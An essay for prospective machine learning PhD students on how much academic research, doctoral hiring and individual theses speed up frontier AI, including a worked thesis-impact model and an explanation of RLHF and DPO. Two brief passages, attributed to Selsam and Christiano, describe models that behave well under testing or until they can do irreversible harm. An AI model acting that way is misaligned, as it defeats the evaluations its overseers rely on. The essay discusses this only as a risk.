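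The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. But Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the overall improvement to growth in compute rather than better algorithms. Universities have almost no influence over how much compute companies buy, so at least over those years, academic researchers had little influence over most of the improvement. The formula uses the year of publication to represent all new methods together, so it can't show who was responsible for the rest.

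Gundlach and colleagues name the methods, and their results give industry an even larger share of the credit than Barnett's count does. The transformer came from Google, and the better rule for dividing compute came from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. Together they made up 88% of the progress the study could reconstruct, so universities could have produced at most the remaining 12%.

However, that calculation leaves out FlashAttention, the best academic example. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much arithmetic a method saves, and FlashAttention saves time while doing slightly more arithmetic. The 12% limit therefore applies only to contributions that save arithmetic, a gap they acknowledge.

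In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. When an idea's advantage grows with compute like this, publishing it makes it available to everyone but helps the companies with the most compute far more than anyone else. A student who worries about frontier models in particular therefore can't be much reassured by the argument that open publication benefits everybody equally.

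### The estimate that universities produced 80% of the insights

Another estimate, that around 80% of the insights behind today's AI came from university researchers, seems to contradict all of this. It has circulated among people who work on AI safety since about 2020, and came up in connection with *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay arguing that academics in neighbouring fields do more for safety than people assume. The number comes from a list of insights that the Median Group, a small research organisation, compiled for a model of when AGI might arrive. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* defines an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that makes systems more capable without using more resources.

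A list like this goes back to the beginnings of the field, when universities did much of the research. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, at Cornell. Researchers in San Diego and Pittsburgh introduced the modern form of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each number in a network, and a team led by Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet. Barnett's list contains none of these because it traces each method only to the paper that introduced it, not to the earlier work that paper relied on. Both estimates can therefore be right, since universities may have supplied most of the foundations but only a fifth of the recent additions.

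For someone starting a PhD now, the recent additions are the better guide. The 80% figure also predates most of the methods that Barnett lists, and counting insights gives a minor refinement the same weight as backpropagation. The figure does show that academic research can matter enormously after several decades, but people who fear that AGI will arrive within a few years have little reason to worry about an effect that takes that long.

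### What companies keep secret

Nobody outside the leading companies can make a list like Barnett's for their models. According to the United Nations University, the published descriptions of several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer include the training code, parameter count, size of the training data or length of training. In the count of 16,979 papers on language models, companies that published tended to be less open than others about their models, data and methods.

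This secrecy could bias Barnett's estimate in either direction. Academic research matters more than it appears to if companies use university methods without mentioning them. But a company's own researchers may have found something better years ago, in which case even a celebrated academic result changes nothing there. Meta and DeepSeek are a poor guide to which is more common, because developers that publish their methods may also be more inclined to use published ones.

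Companies can also read everything that universities publish, but they choose how much of their own research to release. A student may therefore never find out that their method improved a closed model, or that a company had already discovered it and kept it secret.

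## How doctoral training supplies people to frontier developers

A doctoral student whose thesis no developer uses can still affect frontier models by going to work for a developer. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a startup from his laboratory to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. Economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute say a wider movement of AI research from universities to large technology firms began with that sale. Companies ignore most university papers but compete hard for the people who write them, so many students probably affect AI progress more through the jobs they take than through their theses.

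### One researcher's career

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam looks back on more than fifteen years of work on AI and warns that AI may destroy humanity. Two sources support the attribution to Selsam. Andhrajyothy's *ఆ ఏఐ మోడల్స్‌తో మానవాళి అంతం* (2026), a report in a Telugu-language newspaper, attributes the same argument to Selsam, and a paper Selsam wrote at Stanford matches the career described in the statement.

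In that paper, *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called NeuroSAT on logic problems. Each problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "A or B" and "not A or not B", and a solution is a set of values that meets every condition. Making A true and B false solves this example. The training label for each problem was a single bit indicating whether a solution existed, but the network also learned to find solutions. It could solve much larger problems than those in training if it ran for more steps. It could also solve other kinds of problems, such as graph coloring, when they were written in the same logical form.

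NeuroSAT was not competitive with the best conventional programs even at its own narrow task, and it had nothing to do with language models. A student who proposed the same project today could fairly call it harmless.

Selsam joined OpenAI almost five years ago and describes helping to pioneer two kinds of work there. The first was optimizing chains of thought, the steps a language model writes out before it answers. The second, more recent, is data-efficient pretraining, which means getting a more capable model from the same amount of text. Selsam thinks models' most important weakness compared with people is the enormous amount of data they need, so data-efficient pretraining is work on a bottleneck.

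One career can't show how often this happens, and even Selsam may not have needed the doctorate. Selsam also worked on programming languages at MIT and on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, at Microsoft Research, and OpenAI might have hired someone with that experience without a PhD. It has hired some researchers just out of high school, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025). Still, Selsam's thesis and later work were both about getting neural networks to reason, so the years at Stanford were probably useful to OpenAI.

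### How many graduates go to industry

The best regular figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to university departments in the United States and Canada every year. Stanford HAI used it to count the first jobs of people with new AI doctorates:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
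| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Industry hired about as many of these graduates in 2024 as in 2022, while the number who stayed in academia nearly doubled. Industry's share was already falling by 2023, when 70% of people with AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs, a figure Fortune (2025) cited when reporting fears of an academic "brain drain." Across computing as a whole, industry's share has hardly changed. In 63 departments that CRA, the association behind the survey, followed over time, 60.4% of new American PhDs with known jobs went to industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. AI PhDs now seem only slightly more likely to go into industry than PhDs in other areas of computing.

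These counts are incomplete. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73% for American institutions. The shares in the table also leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Including them lowers industry's share for 2024 to about 63%.

More importantly, "industry" covers far more than frontier developers. In the survey, a graduate who improves fraud detection at a bank counts the same as one who trains models at Anthropic. So 65% is only an upper limit on the share who went straight to a frontier developer in 2024, and the true share is probably much lower.

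### People who leave universities later, or take a second job

First jobs don't show where researchers end up, because people change employers. The Chicago economists followed 42,000 AI researchers for two decades by linking publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and earnings. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Moves from universities to companies became more frequent after Google published the transformer in 2017. Young researchers accounted for the increase, and many of them went to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are both too young to be in that group, so the study is a poor guide to how many people they attract.

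Industry pay is attractive. Researchers who left academia for good earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within it. The Becker Friedman Institute puts the threshold for the top 1% of earners at $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars.

Those who left also published 65% fewer papers a year and filed many more patents. The drop in publishing matters to anyone who worries mainly about published advances, as Expert 5 did in the 80,000 Hours survey. A researcher at a company may help its competitors less than one who publishes everything, but the company gets the researcher's full working time and can test their ideas at a scale no university can afford.

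Professors can work for companies without leaving their universities. After 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. A student may therefore have an advisor who also works for a company and can make introductions.

### How internships and advisors' contacts lead to jobs

In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) studied 1,757 people with AI doctorates from leading American universities, using career histories, publication records, advisor profiles, surveys and interviews. More than half of the graduates had earned their first degree abroad, and the study compares them with students from the same programs who had earned theirs in the United States.

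The process starts with the choice of advisor. Foreign students, particularly those from low- and middle-income Asian countries such as India and China, had advisors from their home countries more often than expected by chance. These professors understand grades from universities that an American admissions committee may not know, and some have already met the applicants.

PhD students whose advisors had ties to industry were more likely to intern at companies. The link was stronger for immigrants, and especially strong for students from poorer Asian countries at universities with few formal arrangements with companies. Students without professional contacts in America depend more on their advisors' contacts.

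The internship then often leads to a job. The company can watch somebody work for several months and learn more than it would from an unfamiliar degree. Among graduates who worked at top AI firms, people from those Asian countries were substantially more likely than other groups to have entered through an internship. Immigrants were also more likely than other graduates to take industry jobs, especially at top AI firms, even after Fry and Glennon controlled for many other differences.

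A well-connected advisor makes it easier for students who already want to work at a frontier developer to get hired, but we can't conclude that advisors' contacts turn would-be professors into company researchers. Immigrant students reported stronger interest in industry before the PhD began, and students who want a company job may look for an advisor who can help them get one. In an older survey by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, 48% of 254 people with AI doctorates named future job opportunities as a top reason for choosing an American program.

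Access to computing power also draws people to industry. One advisor told Fry and Glennon that students find companies attractive because they "have big compute clusters". In many sciences, going to industry means giving up frontier research, but in AI it can be a way to do that research, so advisors have little reason to discourage the move.

### Training people who want to work on safety

Some students plan to avoid the problem by studying machine learning and then working on safety. Figures from MATS, a program that trains people for AI safety research, suggest that most people with this plan follow through. In one analysis, 49% of its alumni were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone at MATS has since given a less favorable figure, based on data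 that follow alumni over time, of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. The same person guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought 10 was also a reasonable estimate. On either guess, MATS does far more good than harm. The reasoning is that safety research is a much smaller field. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

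This arithmetic will not persuade people whose main goal is more time before AGI, since for them 500 extra capabilities researchers are a loss whatever happens to the ratio. One critic also doubted that all the safety jobs should count as a benefit, because making today's models behave well makes them more useful and may speed up progress without helping to control systems much more capable than people.

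Another objection is that efforts to recruit people who worry about AI helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies are counted as a result of the recruiting, the harm may outweigh everything else it achieved. Defenders reply that the same efforts also created most of the movement that now tries to reduce the risk. They add that AI now attracts so much money that a few more recruits speed it up much less than they once did. I find no way to estimate the net effect reliably.

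MATS alumni are also unusual because they applied to an AI safety program, so their record is evidence of how people committed to safety act rather than how the average machine learning graduate does.

### Critch's worry about false reassurance

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had a different concern about sending people who care about safety into capabilities research. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018), he warns that they will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work is relevant to safety. Companies would then fill up with people who care about safety but do nothing useful for it, and everyone else would feel safer than they should. He explicitly sets aside the fears that these people will speed up AI or fail to change a company's culture.

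Critch compares them to environmentalists who study the roots of an obscure tree and tell themselves that they are working on climate change. When asked how the research will help, the environmentalists offer a long chain of maybes. Critch objects only to calling this climate work, not to studying the tree. He contrasts them with scientists who have estimated their chance of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air.

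Critch advises individual students to go to a good graduate school, learn whatever helps them understand safety, and not worry early on about whether their research contributes anything. Once they know enough to contribute, Critch says, they should work on safety directly and start thinking about the effects of what they produce. This seems sensible for a first project, but it postpones the hard question of what effects the research has until the student may have a job offer from a frontier developer and many reasons to accept it.

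One reader of Critch's advice objected that the line between capabilities and safety is less clear than the advice suggests. The reader gave the example of data efficiency, which looks like capabilities research but might also let a model learn what people value from fewer examples. The reader was unsure which effect was larger. Selsam later worked on data-efficient pretraining at OpenAI.

### Whether colleagues change a newcomer's mind

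A related fear is that people who join a developer gradually adopt its worldview. Comments by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, give this some support. According to TechSpot (2026), Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. A newcomer could accept this reasoning without becoming less afraid.

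Many staff at these companies are openly afraid. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) summarizes a CNN report in which a researcher who had recently left one company said most people in the community would admit there is some chance of AI killing everyone. Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, offered to give up all their equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

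Selsam had expected language models to become an ordinary, limited technology, as earlier approaches to AI had, but grew more worried while at OpenAI. In the statement, Selsam now argues that developing AI more slowly is not enough, because models increasingly recognize when researchers are testing them and will behave well in tests regardless of what they would do if nobody could stop them. Selsam also says that many AI researchers accept that alignment is unsolved but expect better models to help solve it. That belief is convenient for people whose job is to build better models, though it could still be true.

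So some people who work at a developer remain worried, and some of them continue the work anyway. These examples come from people who chose to speak publicly, and someone whose concern faded over several years would have little reason to announce it. Measuring the effect properly would require asking the same people about their views before they joined and again years later.

People who share these fears have made opposite choices. In the same month that Coxon left Anthropic, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required. A LessWrong commenter replying to the statement thought this was a mistake and argued that AGI companies had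 already captured much of the AI safety field.

Christiano joined a committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. His decision is a weak precedent for a new graduate who joins to train better models, because that graduate has no such authority and adds directly to capabilities.

### Whether this route is inevitable

Doctoral training does not inevitably supply people to frontier developers, because graduates choose their jobs. About a third of new AI PhD graduates stayed in academia in 2024, and many of the others went to companies that don't build frontier models. Graduates who do join a frontier developer can later leave, whereas a published method remains available to every developer.

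Pay, compute and visa rules all constrain where graduates work. Large companies offer higher pay and more compute, and demand for skilled people has grown quickly. Advertisements for jobs that involve AI software grew by 31.7% a year between 2015 and 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, while relevant doctorates grew by 2.9% a year. Foreign graduates also need permission to stay in America. A company must enter a lottery to sponsor the usual work visa, and about 42% of applications succeeded in fiscal year 2022. Universities are exempt from the limit on these visas, so an academic job is legally safer for some graduates, even though it pays less.

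A graduate who stays in academia also influences the supply of researchers, because a new professor may train a dozen students, some of whom will go to frontier developers.

This route may also matter less by the time students who start now finish. Christiano cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to do all AI research by itself within 18 months, and he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The median American computing doctorate takes 5.7 years. One researcher told CNN that companies will soon be able to replace many of their staff with models that do the job equally well. If that happens, a student who begins a PhD in 2027 may graduate after frontier developers have stopped needing many new researchers. However, students can do internships before then or leave for a company without finishing.

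An applicant who wants to avoid frontier developers should consider the advisor's contacts as well as the thesis topic, and can look up where the group's former students work. A group that studies tumour scans but sends most of its graduates to OpenAI may do more for frontier capabilities than one that designs optimizers and sends its graduates to universities.

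## Whether one student's contribution makes a difference

A reader of a popular blog once wrote that they were thinking about a machine learning PhD but feared having to do capabilities research to get it. Another reader replied that, in that case, they should at least make sure the research wasn't particularly important. This advice later came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Rob Bensinger's 2022 essay about Nate Soares's case against capabilities work, where two commenters disagreed about whether one student's contribution makes a difference.

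### The exchange on LessWrong

The first commenter thought the advice was bad. They argued that AGI would arrive later by a small but real amount if OpenAI dropped out of the race to build it, whereas the delay would be "about zero" if a bright PhD candidate did. They added that a student who spends years avoiding hard thought about AI loses a lot, because people learn the most early in their careers.

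While studying deep learning, the commenter kept having ideas for improving it. When they tried these ideas, they usually found that the ideas failed or that somebody had already published them, but they learned something from each attempt. Avoiding the ideas out of caution would not have delayed AGI, and the commenter would have understood AI less and feared it more, because an untested idea can easily look like a breakthrough.

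The second commenter agreed that beginners should try out their ideas, including ones that sound like capabilities research, but rejected the argument based on a student's effect being "about zero". Almost nobody can expect to speed up anything important by months, including solving alignment. The relevant questions are whether doing the PhD has better expected results than not doing it, and which kind of PhD has the best. A small effect still has a size and a direction, and the student can influence both. This commenter thought it was a bad idea to seek out work on the critical path to AGI in a job that requires publishing. A student can learn a lot by rebuilding published systems or testing how robust they are.

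Applicants who think one person can't do noticeable harm in capabilities research need a reason to think one person can do noticeable good in safety research. The safety field's much smaller size is one such reason, but they have to argue for it.

The two sides are closer on learning than they seem. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey thought that for junior staff at AI companies, the skills they gain probably do more good than their capabilities work does harm. Expert 6 told students to choose whichever project would teach them the most, but advised people in general to avoid bottleneck work, even if they would learn from it, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or came with careful safeguards. A student can follow both pieces of advice, because plenty of instructive projects, such as work on tumour scans, don't involve bottlenecks. The second commenter thought that even the first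 commenter's favorite exercise, trying to beat the record on an Atari game, was mostly irrelevant to cutting-edge capabilities.

### How small "about zero" is

Expert 8's figure of one part in 6,000 gives a rough size for "about zero". If all NeurIPS 2021 authors contributed equally and nothing else drove progress, each would account for about seven hours' worth of progress every five years.

That estimate is probably too high. In the same LessWrong discussion, the first commenter guessed that if 20% of capabilities researchers left the field, progress would slow by only 5 to 10%, because each additional researcher adds less and compute drives about half of progress. The same discount reduces one author's share to between two and four hours. A typical student's share is probably smaller still because, as another participant pointed out, an hour's work at a company with plenty of chips and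 well-tested software achieves far more than an hour's work by a student who is short of both.

Expert 9's claim that a few people cause much of the progress is consistent with this average. Suppose that the top 1% of the 6,000 authors produce half of all progress. Before any discount, each of those 60 people accounts for about 15 days of progress in five years, and everybody else for less than four hours each. Expert 8 could then be right about the average researcher and Expert 9 about the best ones. Progress in methods seems concentrated, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could reconstruct to two ideas. Expert 9 concluded that very talented people should choose their work with particular care, because one who picks safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up alignment.

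Besides arguing that one student's share is small, Expert 8 believed that speeding up AI in 2022 did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being well placed later. The expert also said that the argument from small shares does not apply to large companies or funders.

### A simple model of one thesis

Dividing progress equally among researchers can't distinguish one thesis from another. A slightly better model is:

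expected effect = chance of uptake × days of frontier progress gained if developers use the result

The effect lasts only until somebody else would have found the same thing, because developers would have had it from then on anyway.

The table applies the model to two imaginary theses. The numbers are illustrative, though the gain for the exceptional thesis is based on FlashAttention, which beat a well-optimized training record by 15%. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold per year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is equivalent to a further 2.8-fold growth per year. Multiplied together, these rates give about 11.6-fold growth per year, so a 15% speedup is worth log 1.15 ÷ log 11.6 of a year, or about 21 days.

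| | Typical thesis | Exceptional thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that frontier developers use it | 1% | 100% |
| Frontier progress gained if they do | 1 day | 21 days |
| Expected effect | 14 minutes | 21 days |
| Time until someone else would have found it | 3 months | 1 year |

"About zero" fairly describes the typical thesis's effect on frontier AI progress. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the thesis changes nothing at the frontier. In the remaining case, the frontier is one day ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and that lead lasts three months.

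But applicants don't know which kind of thesis they will write. If one thesis in 1,000 is exceptional and the rest are typical, the average effect is about 45 minutes, two thirds of which comes from the exceptional thesis. If one in 100 is exceptional, the average rises to more than five hours, and nearly all of it comes from the exceptional ones. Nobody knows the proportion, so any estimate of the average is mostly a guess about how often a student produces something like FlashAttention.

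The average of forty-five minutes also describes no actual thesis, since it is three times the effect of a typical thesis and about 1/700 of the effect of an exceptional one. A student can reasonably use it before starting a PhD, when they know little about how the research will turn out. A third-year student whose method has just made training 15% faster knows much more, and would be wrong to take comfort from the average.

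### If someone else would have found it anyway

The last row of the table matters as much as the others. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests that a company without a particular method can usually find it, copy it or do without it within months. It is only rough evidence, because two companies can build equally capable models using different ideas.

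How soon somebody else finds a result also depends on the topic. Another comment in the LessWrong discussion noted that mainstream research is easier to replace, since other people are likely to have the same idea within a few months or years. Unusual research will probably have no effect on when AGI arrives, but any effect it does have could be large. A student who moves from a crowded topic to an obscure one may therefore produce results that are less likely to be used but that others would take longer to find.

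Replaceability also limits how far a thesis can change the date of AGI. Suppose a student's method puts developers 21 days ahead, and someone else would have found it a year later. If AGI arrives during that year, it arrives up to 21 days early. If AGI arrives three years after the student's work, the date hardly moves, because developers would have had the method by then anyway. Some of the head start may last, for instance if a company earned more money or did useful research with the better model while it was ahead.

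The argument becomes weaker when many people rely on it. If five students are about to find the same method, each can truthfully say that withdrawing would make little difference, though the method would arrive much later if all five withdrew. Soares's point that each refusal adds a little time still holds, but the first student to withdraw delays the method only until another student finds it, perhaps a few weeks later.

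### Comparison with a company's decision

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later as a result. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research and work at other companies continue during the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow it further.

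On these figures, one exceptional thesis could bring AI forward by as much as Anthropic's decision delays it, which would take about 250 typical theses. The table's estimate of 21 days for the exceptional thesis may be too high, because it assumes that cheaper training leads directly to earlier capabilities. Six weeks without pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities by only about a seventeenth of that time, and at the same ratio the thesis would bring AI forward by little more than one day. The reduction is probably smaller for a published method, because every developer can use it, while Anthropic delayed only its own training. So an exceptional thesis probably brings AI forward by between one day and three weeks, which is still remarkable for a few students and a professor.

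Rules about how companies use their models could matter far more than one student's contribution. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland predicts would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are the middles of very wide ranges.

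No ordinary thesis comes close to that. People who mainly want to slow AI down could probably do more by helping to get such a rule adopted than by avoiding a slightly risky thesis topic. But one person's influence on a law is also small and hard to estimate, and most students can do both.

### Keeping a worrying result private

Both LessWrong commenters said a student who unexpectedly finds something dangerous could choose not to publish it. The second suggested putting it in a filing cabinet and walking away.

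Soares also recommended secrecy, as a less demanding option for researchers unwilling to stop capabilities work altogether. In Bensinger's account, this includes not announcing that something is possible, even without explaining how, presumably because others who learn that it works will know where to look. Soares accepted that secrecy is only a partial remedy. Information leaks out over time, so private work still brings AGI closer, though possibly by much less than published work does.

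A doctoral student has less control over whether a result stays private than someone working alone. The advisor, who is usually a co-author, sees results long before they are finished. Other students in the group may hear about them too, and the university may require publications. Once a student has presented a result to the group, keeping it private requires everyone else to agree.

Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey saw a similar problem in companies. The expert warned that teams that promise to become secretive when it matters will usually first publish smaller findings that lead others straight to their main insights. They may justify this by saying that they can't hire the best people without publishing. A student who needs papers to find a job has much the same incentive to publish. Expert 6 thought that withholding work can sometimes remove the harm entirely, but that such precautions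 fail easily and may also deprive alignment researchers of something useful.

Withholding a worrying result is most practical early in a PhD, when it comes from one of several projects. A second-year student can drop that project, publish something else and lose perhaps a few months. For a fifth-year student whose whole thesis depends on the result, keeping it private may mean giving up the degree. The results most worth withholding are also the hardest to withhold, because a method that every frontier developer wants would make a student's career. By the table's measure, one such result matters as much as about 2,000 typical theses.

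The student also has to recognise the danger in time, which is hard when an idea's benefit shows only on large models. FlashAttention could report how much faster its program ran, but a student with a new architecture might publish it in good faith and learn how important it was only after a company had tried it on a model thousands of times larger.

Publishing quietly is a possible compromise. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that excitement about a result does more harm than the paper itself, and guessed that the publicity around OpenAI's GPT-3 made it easier for researchers at Google to get money and support for PaLM, its own large language model. Another doubted that good capabilities work could go unnoticed when so many people follow the field. Avoiding publicity is a small sacrifice for a student and probably does some good, but it won't hide a large speedup from companies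 that are looking for one.

The option of not publishing is a useful safeguard against surprises, but it is a poor reason to choose a bottleneck topic.

### Whether AI research agents shrink a student's share

The calculations so far assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI's boost to their coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold within seven months. They probably overestimate the boost, but the increase is still large.

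Companies also use AI for the kind of bottleneck work that a student might do. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic and other companies have used models for years to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. Amodei calls these uses mundane, but FlashAttention also made calculations on chips more efficient, so agents may eventually compete with exceptional theses as well as typical ones.

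AI can't yet entirely replace human researchers. In the same passage, Amodei writes that no model can build its own successor without human intervention, but that one may be able to soon.

Research agents affect both parts of the simple model. They shorten the time until somebody else finds a result, because a company can set thousands of agents to work on a promising problem. This makes most theses easier to replace. But agents might also raise the chance of uptake. Companies ignore most academic papers partly because testing an idea takes a skilled engineer's time, and an agent could read every new paper and test the plausible ideas using little of that time. A modest improvement that nobody would have tested in 2022 might then reach a frontier model, though it would give developers only a short head start.

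Students can use agents too, which may help them get more out of the little compute they have. This won't make up for the difference in budgets, since a frontier developer can run many more agents and give each of them more chips.

Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may not publish an important paper until 2029. If models do most AI research by then, a single student's share of progress will probably be well below Expert 8's figure of one part in 6,000. If companies still depend on people for the most original ideas, an exceptional thesis could matter about as much as the table suggests, while a typical one would matter even less.

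## How research topics differ, including those labelled safety

Students can't decide to write an exceptional thesis, but they can choose a topic, and some topics are far more useful to frontier developers than others. The table gives a rough judgement of how much a successful thesis on each of nine topics would advance capabilities. The effect can vary more within a topic than between topics, since developers ignore most new optimizers, for example.

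| Topic | Likely capability impact | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency and architectures | High if the method works at scale | Cheaper training helps every large model |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | High | Better reasoning helps with many tasks at once |
| Post-training | Moderate, sometimes high | It makes existing abilities more useful, and developers can adopt it cheaply |
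| Interpretability | Low so far, uncertain in future | Understanding a model may suggest how to improve it |
| Evaluation | Usually low | A test adds no ability, but developers may train towards it |
| Robustness | Low | It mostly prevents failures |
| Theory | Very low, with rare exceptions | Few theorems lead to a new training method |
| Applications | Very low | The student uses a model without improving it |
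| Social and legal study | Close to zero | It produces no method for a developer to use |

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, so that it does better when it can reason for longer. Tillman (2026) thinks this method has probably sped up progress in general capabilities, so a student who improves it is working on something every frontier developer wants.

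Evaluation is harder to classify because its effect depends on what the test measures. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a good benchmark makes a research goal concrete and draws many people to work on it. That helps safety if the benchmark measures honesty, but a benchmark for long programming tasks mainly gives developers a target for improving capabilities.

People often describe interpretability, robustness and some kinds of evaluation and post-training as safety research. Research with that label can still advance capabilities, as the history of post-training shows, so choosing one of these topics may not be enough for a student who wants to avoid doing so.

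### How models learn from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers who cared about alignment did much of the early work on it, and companies then used it to build chatbots. It usually has three steps:

1. Engineers train a pretrained model further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices.
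3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher scores.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance, and equal scores give 50%.

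In the last step, training maximises the model's score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model might start giving strange answers that the reward model scores wrongly, or keep repeating the same high-scoring answer.

Training a model on human preferences works the same way whatever those preferences are. If people pick honest answers over flattering ones, the model becomes more honest, and if they pick code that works, it becomes a better programmer. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that people generally prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across ordinary tasks can raise general capabilities, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. To reduce it, they suggested that safety researchers teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences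 about tasks.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because it involves several networks and the model has to keep writing new text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO is the Stanford method that Meta used for Llama 3.

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability after training. For any set of scores r, mathematicians already knew which model strikes the best balance between a high score and a small penalty:

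π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would require adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the score in terms of the model:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

The formula for predicting which of two answers people will prefer uses only the difference between the answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels out. The remaining score depends only on how much more likely the model has become to give an answer, so the model can serve as its own reward model.

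DPO adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the model now implies an 80% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, the same change implies only 53%, so training moves the model further from its starting point. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could break down.

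In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF did, and matched or beat it at summarizing and at answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler and more stable.

DPO is useful for safety because a university group can use it to make an open model more honest, or to study how such training fails. It's useful to developers for the same reasons. Rafailov and colleagues described control over a model's behavior as necessary for systems that are both safe and good at their tasks. Their example was a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the best programmers in its training data. Training an assistant to do this aligns it, in the sense that it does what its makers intend, and also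 makes it a better product.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had always expected simple RLHF to have problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well only until it can do irreversible harm. The remedies that interested him, such as having AI systems help people judge, also required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered that impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would take the harder problems seriously.

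On capabilities, Christiano argued that RLHF still had little effect on companies' income, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became more valuable. He also argued, much as Expert 6 did about slack, that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt when they caught up.

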